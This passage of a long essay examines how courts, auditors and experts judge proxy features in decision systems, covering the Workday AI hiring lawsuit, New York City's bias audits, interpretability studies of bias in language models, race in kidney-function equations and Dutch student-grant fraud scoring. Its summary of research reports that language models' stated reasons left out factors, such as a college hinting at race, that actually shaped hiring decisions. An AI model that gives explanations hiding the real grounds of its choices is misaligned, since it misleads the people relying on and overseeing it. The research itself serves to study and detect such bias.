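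That ruling also concerned proxies. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can pick up medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example of these "proxy indicators". Lin let the claim proceed but did not have to decide whether a gap in employment is a proxy for disability. Duane Morris points out that Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add the theory, and had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient.

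Workday then sought an immediate appeal of the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

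Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says the case concerns three features of its software, which two companies built and trained on different data:

- Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting.
- Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider.

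Each customer decides whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says the plaintiffs report the same experience, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

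The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. Applicants could describe both sets of employers the same way even if the software had halved their chances. Comparing rejection rates would be more informative, if the comparison allowed for differences between the jobs. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove a disparity between older and younger applicants.

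Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday denies all the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools look only at job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

### Why no judge has ruled on a feature

All the decisions so far concern who can sue, whom they can sue, and what evidence they can get. A plaintiff pleading disparate impact must identify a specific employment practice, and in 2024 Lin accepted that the screening tools as a whole were one. So Mobley did not have to show that Morehouse, or anything else on his résumé, had lowered a score.

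The plaintiffs might win their race claim without naming a feature. Since 1991 Title VII has let plaintiffs treat an entire decision process as one practice if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The defence would then have to prove that the process was job-related and necessary. A ruling against Workday on this basis could leave its engineers unsure what to change.

Employers use scores differently, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of one feature. One employer may interview only strong matches, while another may ignore the score. The features may also be combinations of wording that nobody has named. If a model scores a résumé lower because of its phrasing, and older applicants phrase things differently, a judge has no named feature to allow or forbid.

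### What New York City's audits measure

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023 without asking about features at all. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool advances these applicants to an interview:

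| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| White women | 800 | 152 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 400 | 72 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 600 | 90 | 15% | 0.75 |

The ratio for Black women is 15/20, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule of thumb in employment law. The ratios for women compared with men (0.89) and for Black compared with white applicants (0.83) are both above it. The shortfall appears only in the combination of sex and race, which the city requires auditors to report.

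When a tool scores applicants but doesn't select any, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants and compares those shares. This can miss a disparity among the highest scores. Suppose three-quarters of applicants are white and the rest are Black, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, which contains 12% of the white applicants and 4% of the Black applicants, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

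The audit does not test whether anything the tool uses is related to the job. A tool that requires a nursing licence for a nursing post and one that marks down graduates of historically Black colleges could produce the same published ratio of 0.75. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very low one. It leaves out age and disability, so an audit would provide no information about the claim of the 15,000 people in the Workday collective.

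*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have some discretion in deciding whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in December 2025, called it "ineffective". According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the main faults were misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation,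 and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

Since October 2026, Mills reports, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives employers a reason to disclose test results that they could otherwise keep privileged.

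### Marking a model's internal features one by one

A judge could rule on a learned feature if someone could extract it and say what it represents. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper. They used biographies to train a classifier that tells professors from nurses, built on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or sex. Their method for correcting it, called SHIFT, works as follows:

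1. **Extract the features.** At each word, a layer of Pythia-70M produces a list x of 512 numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite the list as x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where each v is a fixed pattern and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. It has 32,768 patterns to draw on, but training penalises it for using many at once. The patterns are the features.
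2. **Find those that matter.** The effect of removing a feature is roughly −f × (∂m/∂f), where m is the classifier's output. If f is 2 and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of f, removing the feature lowers m by about 0.6. This step left 67 features.
3. **Judge them.** A person reads passages in which each feature is active and decides whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant, such as features that respond to female pronouns and names.
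4. **Remove the irrelevant ones** by setting them to zero. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the same one-sided data.

They tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches sex | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
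| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column of figures shows how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse, so 50% means that sex no longer predicts its answer. The original classifier was right about nearly all male professors and female nurses but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses. After the researchers removed features and retrained it, it did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing features at random made no difference, so the gain came from the researchers' judgements about which features to remove.

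Those judgements were easy because a pronoun is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A hiring tool might contain a feature that responds to "captain of the women's rugby team", which indicates both sex and leadership. Another might respond to long gaps between jobs, which an employer could call a lack of recent experience and Hughes calls a sign of illness. Reading more passages would show what such a feature responds to, but a person would still have to decide whether an employer may use it.

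### How far to trust a feature's label

Even an accurate sense of relevance does not help if the label is wrong, and there is much evidence that labels can be. A person infers a label from passages in which the feature is active, and these may not show where it unexpectedly fails to activate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter but stayed inactive for some of those words because a more specific feature activated instead. Similarly, someone who deleted a feature labelled "female" could leave information about gender in features for particular names.

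The list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, 30% of the features were shared across runs. Two auditors could therefore examine the same hiring model and give a court largely different lists.

A label that sounds sensible may not describe anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated tests rated many of the features the autoencoders found about as interpretable as those from trained models. Earlier, Huang and colleagues had checked explanations that GPT-4 wrote for single neurons in a smaller model. Even the explanations scored as most confident were often wrong about when a neuron was active, and they were of little use for predicting what it did.

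The result with the biographies still holds, because the researchers checked the classifier's behaviour as well as its labels. But that check required knowing each person's sex and profession. The plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case does not have applicants' ages, so could not run the equivalent test for age.

### Deleting race and sex under realistic prompts

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks avoided labelling hundreds of features by looking for only two, race and sex. In their 2025 paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they asked language models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed most bias. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept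 only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of what the Workday plaintiffs allege. But Wilson and Caliskan reported in 2024 that models which match résumés to job descriptions by similarity favoured names associated with white people in 85% of their tests. The direction of bias in one system is therefore poor evidence of its direction in another, and neither study tested Workday's software.

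Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and left only a college affiliation as a clue to race. The models still treated candidates differently, which supports Mobley's claim that a tool could infer race from a candidate's college. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this.

To correct the gaps, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on text associated with each group and found the direction u in which the averages differed. They then replaced each list of activations x with

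x′ = x − (u·x)u + cu,

where u has length 1 and c is the midpoint between the groups. If one group averages 5 in this direction and the other 1, everyone moves to 3. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, while the models kept most of their general ability.

The researchers decided in advance that race and sex should not affect who gets an interview, because the law protects those traits. They did not have to decide whether a particular college or hobby was relevant. This avoids most arguments about individual features, but it works only for traits that someone has thought to look for. Removing a direction for race would not necessarily remove the effect of age or illness.

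### Sorting a résumé into reasons and proxies

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, ruled on the parts of a résumé instead. They generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, drawing on American population surveys so that education, experience, names and places varied with sex and race much as they do in reality. Language models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Using path-specific effects, the approach applied to Berkeley's admissions, the researchers divided the effect of sex or race on the score into a direct part and two indirect ones:

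- The **business-necessity** route runs through education and years of experience.
- The **redlining** route runs through names and addresses.

They tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, protected attribute and résumé format. A combination can fit more than one of these patterns:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
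| Direct and indirect effects cancelled, leaving no overall gap | 6 of 120 |
| Only the business-necessity route had an effect | 6 of 120 |
| Only the redlining route had an effect | 6 of 120 |
| Both indirect routes had an effect | 53 of 120 |

A New York City audit would probably miss the second pattern because an impact ratio measures only the overall gap. The audit also could not distinguish the third pattern from the fourth, although Yu and colleagues consider one potentially lawful and the other not.

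The researchers take the first pattern to mean that a model inferred someone's sex or race from clues such as the name and used it directly. But rules generated the text of each résumé from a few recorded facts, so a model that wasn't given a photograph could learn a candidate's sex only through those facts, chiefly the first name. An effect that runs through a name belongs to the redlining route. Part of that effect may have looked direct because the researchers grouped variables with many values into broader categories.

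Yu and colleagues based their two categories on American employment law and call them one plausible choice among several. Years of experience count as a business necessity in *PopResume*, but people who have been seriously ill tend to have fewer, and Hughes alleges in the Workday case that the resulting gap is a proxy. An employer could also defend using an address if a job required someone nearby. Moving either variable to the other category would change how much of a gap looks lawful without changing any model's scores.

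The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot confirm how well their method measures a model's true bias. They propose building models with a known bias along one route to test whether the method finds it, but they have not yet done so.

### Reasons that models do not give

A recruiter can ask a model to explain its decision, but the explanation may leave out factors that influenced it. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, tests for such omissions in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model reads a set of applications and proposes factors that might influence decisions. The system then rewrites applications to vary one of these factors, such as whether the candidate speaks Spanish, and checks whether the decisions change. It flags any factor that makes a statistically significant difference but that the model under test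 does not cite as a reason.

Testing many proposed features risks false alarms. If a researcher tests 100 features that have no effect at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to matter by chance, so the system applies a stricter threshold. It found effects of sex and race that earlier studies had identified by hand, as well as effects of features its designers had not specified, including Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing.

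This method comes closest to finding features that nobody has named, and it needs no access to the model's internals. An outside expert could use it on a hiring tool that accepts test applications. But it defines a bias as an influence that the model does not mention, whether or not that influence is fair. Proficiency in English is a legitimate reason to prefer one candidate for a job answering customers' calls, but it may be a proxy for national origin when the job is packing boxes. The method would flag English proficiency in both cases if the model left it out of its explanation, and in neither case if the model gave it as the reason.

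## The race term in kidney-function equations

The contested feature in kidney medicine, race, was visible on American laboratory reports. Routine blood test results listed two estimates of kidney function, a higher one for African American patients and a lower one for everyone else. In 2020 two medical societies set up a task force of doctors, scientists and patients to review the practice, and in 2021 it recommended an equation without race.

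The equations used race itself as a proxy for something about the body that nobody had identified, whereas in other models a postal code or a college may be a proxy for race. The pattern had held in several large studies, so it was not spurious in the sense of failing on new data, but people disagreed about whether medicine should use it.

### From blood creatinine to an estimate

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. GFR figures below are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 for over three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it, which is too laborious for routine care. Laboratories instead estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the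 blood when the kidneys filter less.

The level of creatinine in the blood also depends on how much the body makes. A muscular young man can have a higher level than a frail old woman whose kidneys work equally well, so the equations adjust for age and sex. The adjustment for race dates from 1999, when researchers considered 16 variables in building a new equation from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets. Black participants had higher creatinine on average than white participants with the same measured GFR, so the equation raised Black patients' estimates by about 20%.

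Only 187 of the 1,628 patients behind that equation were Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at people's skin. In 2009, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies for a new equation and found a similar difference. The new equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

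Body composition does not fully explain the difference in creatinine, according to *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*, although many doctors took the multiplier to represent greater muscle mass. In the task force's interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, Delgado, Baweja and colleagues acknowledged that nobody understood the reasons for the difference.

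### One patient under both equations

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant waiting list, lets adults who are not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time when their GFR is 20 or lower. Waiting time helps decide who is offered a kidney first, so a small difference in estimated GFR near that threshold can matter a great deal.

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the CKD-EPI equations are

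2009: GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

For a Black man aged 50 with a creatinine level of 3.7, the 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.1810 × 0.7003 = 17.9 before the race term and 17.9 × 1.159 = 20.7 after it, so he cannot start accumulating waiting time. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1833 × 0.7327 = 19.1, so he can.

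| Man aged 50 | 2009, Black | 2009, not Black | 2021, any race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated GFR with creatinine of 3.7 | 20.7 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Creatinine at which the estimate falls to 20 | 3.81 | 3.37 | 3.56 |

The second row shows that the 2021 equation did more than remove a multiplier. Black men now qualify at a lower creatinine level, and other men at a higher one. A white man of 50 with creatinine of 3.45 had an estimate of 19.5 under the 2009 equation and has one of 20.7 under the 2021 equation, so he now has to wait until his kidneys get a little worse.

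### The dispute over the multiplier

Critics objected to the race term's basis and its effects. Race is a social category only loosely related to ancestry, and the equation classified everyone as Black or not Black, even though many people have mixed backgrounds. Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly three times the rate of white Americans and are less likely to be put on the transplant list. By making their kidneys look healthier, the race term could delay both referral to a specialist and placement on the list.

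The American Society of Transplant Surgeons objected that two clinically identical patients could differ in their eligibility for a transplant, in its response to OPTN's public consultation *Reassess Inclusion of Race in Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Equation* (2021). Other respondents pointed out that the equations for children leave race out, so a Black patient's estimate could jump when the patient turns 18. Several patients on an OPTN committee hadn't known that the race term existed.

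Defenders of the race term replied that it corrected an error. If Black patients have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, an equation that ignores this will make their kidneys look worse than they are. Doctors would then give some of them a false diagnosis, withhold a drug or lower its dose. One participant in the OPTN consultation added that a false diagnosis could make insurance harder to get. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) mainly argues that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR.

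Social conditions affect diet, work and health, and through them the body, so a social category can predict a physical quantity. This defence therefore holds up against the objection that race is a social category. The critics have a better argument in Justice Stevens's point about women's pensions, that an average may be true of a group but not fit an individual member. But every equation of this kind applies group averages to individuals, including the averages for age and sex that both sides accepted.

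Evidence that the term had harmed patients was also weaker than the debate suggested. Delgado and colleagues wrote that research had not conclusively attributed disparities in care to the term. Researchers had documented late referrals and low transplant rates among Black patients before laboratories routinely estimated GFR, so the multiplier could have worsened these disparities but did not create them.

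### Hospitals that acted alone

Some hospitals acted before there was a national decision. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017. At San Francisco General Hospital, a small group of staff and trainees persuaded the laboratory to relabel the two estimates "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Titus (2021) quotes Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine, as saying that the change "stereotyped ethnic groups even more" and that others at the hospital had not known about the lobbying.

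The laboratory in San Francisco changed its reports without involving the people affected, much like a lender's engineer who deletes a column. A patient could also get a different estimate by going to a different hospital. In a survey of transplant programmes that the American Society of Transplantation reported to OPTN, 15% of the centres that replied had removed race by early 2021, 46% planned to, and 39% did not plan to. Those that had removed it or planned to were choosing among several replacements.

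### How the task force reached its recommendation

The National Kidney Foundation (NKF) and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) announced their joint task force in July 2020. Powe and another kidney specialist, Cynthia Delgado, led it. The 14 members also included experts in laboratory medicine, drug dosing, children's kidney disease and public health, as well as two patients who had received transplants, Glenda Roberts and Curtis Warfield. The societies' leaders chose the members, who told one another their initial leanings at the first meeting and agreed to keep their discussions confidential.

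The task force first examined the evidence, then compared the options and finally made recommendations. Titus reports that over more than 40 sessions it heard 97 experts and took testimony from about 450 other people, including students, clinicians, patients and relatives. It listed 26 approaches. Some kept race, some hid it behind labels such as "high value", and some reported the same number regardless of race. Others replaced creatinine or combined it with another marker.

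In their interim report, Delgado and colleagues set out 30 statements and marked each claim in them E for evidence or V for value. They gave an E to the claim that Black adults have higher average creatinine. They gave a V to the claims that disparities in kidney care should not exist and that equations should not be more biased or less accurate for one race than another. Few of the adjudicators in the earlier cases separated evidence from values so openly. Relman Colfax, for example, explained its tolerance for lost accuracy in Upstart's model mainly in statistical terms.

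However, the task force did not label every value judgement. It marked "race and ethnicity are social and not biological constructs" as evidence. That is a fair summary of much research, but leaving race out of an equation on that basis also requires a judgement about what medicine should do, and the list does not include that judgement.

The two societies took that step themselves. In August 2020, they asked a joint task force to examine the inclusion of race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN form joint task force to focus on use*, 2020). The following March, before the interim report appeared, the societies' leaders declared that equations should not include race (National Kidney Foundation, *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function*, 2021). A later update, National Kidney Foundation's *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, described the task as finding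 "a race-free approach". By then the experts were choosing a replacement, and keeping race was hardly an option.

Seven of the 12 race-free approaches came from studies with no Black participants, which counted against them. The task force examined five others in depth, looking at their accuracy, their likely effects on care, and whether every laboratory in the country could adopt them soon. Members were split on some options, and Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021) reports that they did not seek a unified vote on every issue. Powe said all the members embraced the final solution.

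In September 2021 the task force recommended that laboratories immediately adopt the CKD-EPI creatinine equation refitted without race. It also called for more research and wider use of cystatin C, another blood marker of kidney function. Powe and some other members belonged to the group that developed the new equation, and one of them, Lesley Inker, led the study that tested it. These members understood the options unusually well, but they were also judging their own work.

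### Errors for Black and other patients

CKD-EPI tested the equations against measured GFR in 4,050 people whose data it had not used to build them. In the table, a plus sign means the equation made kidneys look healthier than they were. The other columns give the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR and the share that put the patient in the right disease stage.

| Equation | Patients | Median error | Within 30% | Right stage |
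|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | Black | +3.7 | 85.1% | 63.2% |
| | Other | +0.5 | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | Black | −7.1 | 86.4% | 59.2% |
| | Other | +0.5 | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| 2021, fitted without race | Black | −3.6 | 87.2% | 61.8% |
| | Other | +3.9 | 86.5% | 66.7% |
| 2021, with cystatin C added | Black | −0.1 | 90.5% | 68.4% |
| | Other | +2.9 | 90.8% | 70.2% |

Dropping the multiplier, as the Boston hospital had done, left other patients' estimates unchanged and produced the largest error for Black patients. Refitting the equation without race split that error between the groups. In both versions, the groups' median errors differ by about 7.5, compared with 3.2 under the old equation. A creatinine equation without race cannot remove that gap, because it includes no other information about whatever raises creatinine in Black patients.

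The new equation is therefore more equal between the groups by one measure and less equal by another. Median error differs more between the groups than it did under the old equation, which conflicts with the task force's stated opposition to unequal bias. But the share of estimates within 30% of the true value was 4.4 points lower for Black patients under the old equation, and is slightly higher for them under the new one. The task force concluded that the new equation's performance and likely consequences did not disproportionately affect any one group.

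How the error was split between the groups also depended on the share of Black participants in the data, which nobody had chosen to settle a question of fairness. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data used to fit the new equation, more than twice their share of the American population. When the researchers varied that percentage from 0 to 100, the error moved from one group to the other, but the gap between them stayed the same. If the old studies that supplied the data had included fewer Black participants, Black patients would now bear more of the error.

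The test data also included only 14 Black participants, out of 579, with a measured GFR below 30. The table therefore provides little evidence about errors near the transplant threshold of 20, where errors matter most.

Adding cystatin C improved accuracy for both groups and reduced the gap in median error to 3.0. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* summarises a separate study by Hsu and colleagues, which found that removing race from creatinine equations caused systematic misclassification, even after allowing for other known influences on creatinine. With cystatin C, race made no difference to accuracy.

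This part of the case shows most clearly what domain experts can contribute. A court or regulator asked to rule on the race term would probably have heard arguments only for keeping it or deleting it. Specialists knew that refitting the equation without the term differs from deleting it, and that a second blood test, for cystatin C, could make most of the argument unnecessary. But in 2020 Medicare paid $18.52 for that test, compared with $5.12 for a creatinine test, and only about 2% of American laboratories ran it themselves. Adding it to all 250 million creatinine tests done in the country each year would cost about $4.6 billion at the Medicare price.

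### Laboratories, diagnoses and waiting times

American laboratories were slow to adopt GFR estimates. Healio reports that half had adopted them after 8 years and nearly all after 14. The 2021 equation spread faster, at least among the largest companies. Labcorp and Quest both switched to it in 2022. Drug dosing has lagged behind, with many pharmacists still using a 1976 formula that was based on 249 white men and has no race term. Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* describes a November 2024 document urging them to move to the 2021 equation.

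CKD-EPI projected that the new equation would increase the number of Black adults with chronic kidney disease in the United States from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, and reduce the number of other adults with it from 25.2 million to 22.0 million. Williams projects a larger drop, with 5.51 million adults who are not Black losing the diagnosis. Some of them will be spared needless worry and tests. Others have the disease and may miss early treatment, since the new equation tends to overestimate their kidney function. For Black patients, the equation makes missed disease less likely but needless worry and tests more likely.

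For transplants, the gains are easier to see. Nine patients at the Boston hospital qualified for the transplant list because the hospital had dropped the multiplier, and they gained an average of 476 days of waiting time. In July 2022 OPTN barred all US transplant hospitals from using race-based estimates to decide when waiting time begins. It then gave them a year, starting in January 2023, to identify Black candidates who would have qualified sooner without the race term, using old test results, and to correct their dates. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 hospitals had corrected the dates of more than 14,300 Black candidates, who gained about two years on average.

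Unlike the pension ruling in Los Angeles, this correction helped people whom a feature had already disadvantaged. But it could not help anyone who had died or left the list, or patients who had no early blood tests to submit. It also did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving some candidates up the list moved others down.

Whether those others lost something they were entitled to depends on which equation was right. OPTN told the public that the race term could make Black candidates' kidneys seem healthier than they were. The 2021 test data support that on average, but in the data used to build the 2009 equation, its estimates were unbiased for both Black and non-Black patients. Whichever equation was right, OPTN could still defend the correction as a matter of fair treatment, because hospitals had made Black patients reach a higher creatinine level than anyone else before their waiting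 time began.

### Why European bodies chose differently

European specialists had the same studies but reached a different conclusion. The European Renal Association and the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine both advised against adopting the 2021 equation. Most European laboratories had never used the race term, so switching would mainly have changed the results of white patients. Judging by the American test data, their median error would have risen from 0.5 to 3.9. When Fu and colleagues applied the new equation to adults in Stockholm in a 2023 study, the share with an estimated GFR below 60 fell from 5.1% to 3.8% without any change in their actual kidney function.

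Sharing the error between groups makes more sense in a country where about one person in eight is Black than in one where very few are. But the European choice to keep the 2009 equation without race leaves all of the error with Black patients. That error may be smaller in Europe, because Flamant and colleagues found in 2013 that Black Europeans needed a lower multiplier than African Americans. Their finding also suggests that the multiplier never reflected a fixed biological trait of Black people.

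The European bodies preferred an equation from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It divides a patient's creatinine by a reference value, the typical level among healthy people of the same sex in the local population. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the consortium developed the creatinine version without any Black patients, which would have counted against it in the American review. *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* reports that researchers have since validated it in the United States with American reference values.

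With the EKFC equation, the dispute becomes which population should supply the reference value. For patients with poor kidney function, a 10% higher reference value raises the estimate by about 11%. A laboratory that used a separate value for Black patients would in effect be reintroducing a race term. If it used a single value for everyone, it would still have to decide whose average to use.

The two groups of experts could disagree without either misreading the data, because they advised on different populations, and an equation that spreads errors acceptably in one may not do so in the other. But their disagreement weakens the idea that expertise alone determines the ruling. A patient who moved from Boston to Berlin could get a different estimate from the same blood sample, partly because each profession was most concerned to reduce errors for a different group of patients.

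### The medical and the moral parts of the decision

Measuring the errors and establishing that laboratories could run the tests were both medical work. Predicting the effects on patients was too, but the experts were less sure of their predictions. Powe told Titus that many of the task force's projections relied on simulations, which did not account for how doctors and patients would behave.

Specialists have no special authority on how to weigh a Black patient's earlier place on the transplant list against a white patient's missed diagnosis, whether cystatin C is worth billions of dollars a year, or whether a doctor may use race when it improves an estimate. Someone who accepts every figure in the table could prefer the old equation because its median errors were closer together, or reject it because they think laboratories should not sort patients by race for a gain of that size. The two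 patients on the task force and the public forums brought in other views on these questions, but the societies' leaders had already answered the question about using race.

The task force's recommendation had no legal force. Powe said that each institution should look at the data and decide whether the approach was sound. The recommendation gained influence because other bodies acted on it. The National Kidney Foundation changed its online calculators on the day the report came out, and the College of American Pathologists, which runs proficiency tests for laboratories, endorsed the equation. The American Society of Nephrology (2021) asked the groups that write clinical guidelines to do the same. One of them, Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, advised in 2024 against using race to estimate GFR in any region, but let each region choose its own equation.

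Support from other professional bodies can also lapse. The American Society of Transplantation's *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* welcomed the recommendations and agreed that equations should exclude race. In July 2025 the society's board decided to keep that statement online "for historical reference only". OPTN's rule is more durable because transplant hospitals have to follow it, but it covers only the waiting list. A doctor deciding on a drug dose or a referral can still use another equation.

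## Dutch student-grant checks and the role of auditors

For over a decade, DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, chose whom to check for fraud with a rule that did not mention ethnic origin, unlike the kidney equation, whose race term specialists could see. DUO also held no data on students' ethnic origin. Journalists, consultants, statisticians, a regulator and a court all examined the checks before the government agreed to refund the students. The auditors among them could measure the disparity but had no power to end it.

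### A score built from three features

Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024 the difference was about €206 a month for vocational students and €165 for others. After a newspaper reported in 2009 that some students were claiming the larger grant while living at home, the government let DUO visit addresses and impose fines. DUO now only had to make it plausible that a student did not live at their registered address, whereas before it had to prove that the student lived with their parents. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), from 2012 to June 2023 DUO used a formula to score everyone who received the larger grant, and caseworkers then chose which students to visit from the resulting list.

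Staff wrote the formula by hand. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, set it out in a form equivalent to

score = E × (A + R).

E depends on the type of education, from 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. A comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance to their parents' address. R adds up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending on how old they were when they registered away from home. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For students aged 23 or 24 with no extra points, the scores were:

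| Distance from parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 1–2 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 2–5 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 5–10 km | 54 | 50 | 45 | 36 |

At 2–5 km, the type of education alone determined whether a student counted as high risk.

DUO had a plausible reason for each feature. It assumed that younger students leave home less often, and that someone registered near their parents may still live with them. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* reported that DUO also thought vocational students had less need to move out because there are so many vocational colleges.

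Two of the three features also tracked migration background. Vocational students were more likely than university students to have a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a consultancy's investigation for the education ministry, cites official statistics showing that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents settle much closer to home than other young people. Age mostly had the opposite effect, because older students were more likely to have a non-European background and the formula gave them fewer points. But students with that background were strongly overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents, a group that scored close to the maximum.

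Officials had a warning before the checks began. PwC found documents from February 2010 showing that the trial selection mostly picked vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A handover note from June 2010 said misuse seemed more common among minorities, but the next version and the ministry's progress reports to parliament omitted this. PwC found no risk analysis behind the formula and no formal validation of it.

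### From a survey of lawyers to an apology

Journalists made the matter public in June 2023. They approached 70 lawyers who had defended students against DUO, and 32 replied. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reported that, according to these lawyers, 367 of the 376 students they had represented (98%) had a migration background. The survey had weaknesses: fewer than half of the lawyers responded, they judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and students who went to a lawyer may differ from the rest of those DUO checked. But 98% was far above any plausible share of grant recipients. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the use of the formula, and DUO switched to checking students at random.

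The ministry then hired PwC to investigate, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. PwC held 52 interview sessions and reviewed about 3,500 documents. It had no data on students' origins either, so it compared students from neighbourhoods with many residents of migration background to students from neighbourhoods with few. European law sets no numerical limit for such comparisons, so PwC borrowed the American four-fifths rule and inverted the ratio, because being selected for a check was a burden. The caseworkers' step failed this test consistently, while the formula failed it only in some years.

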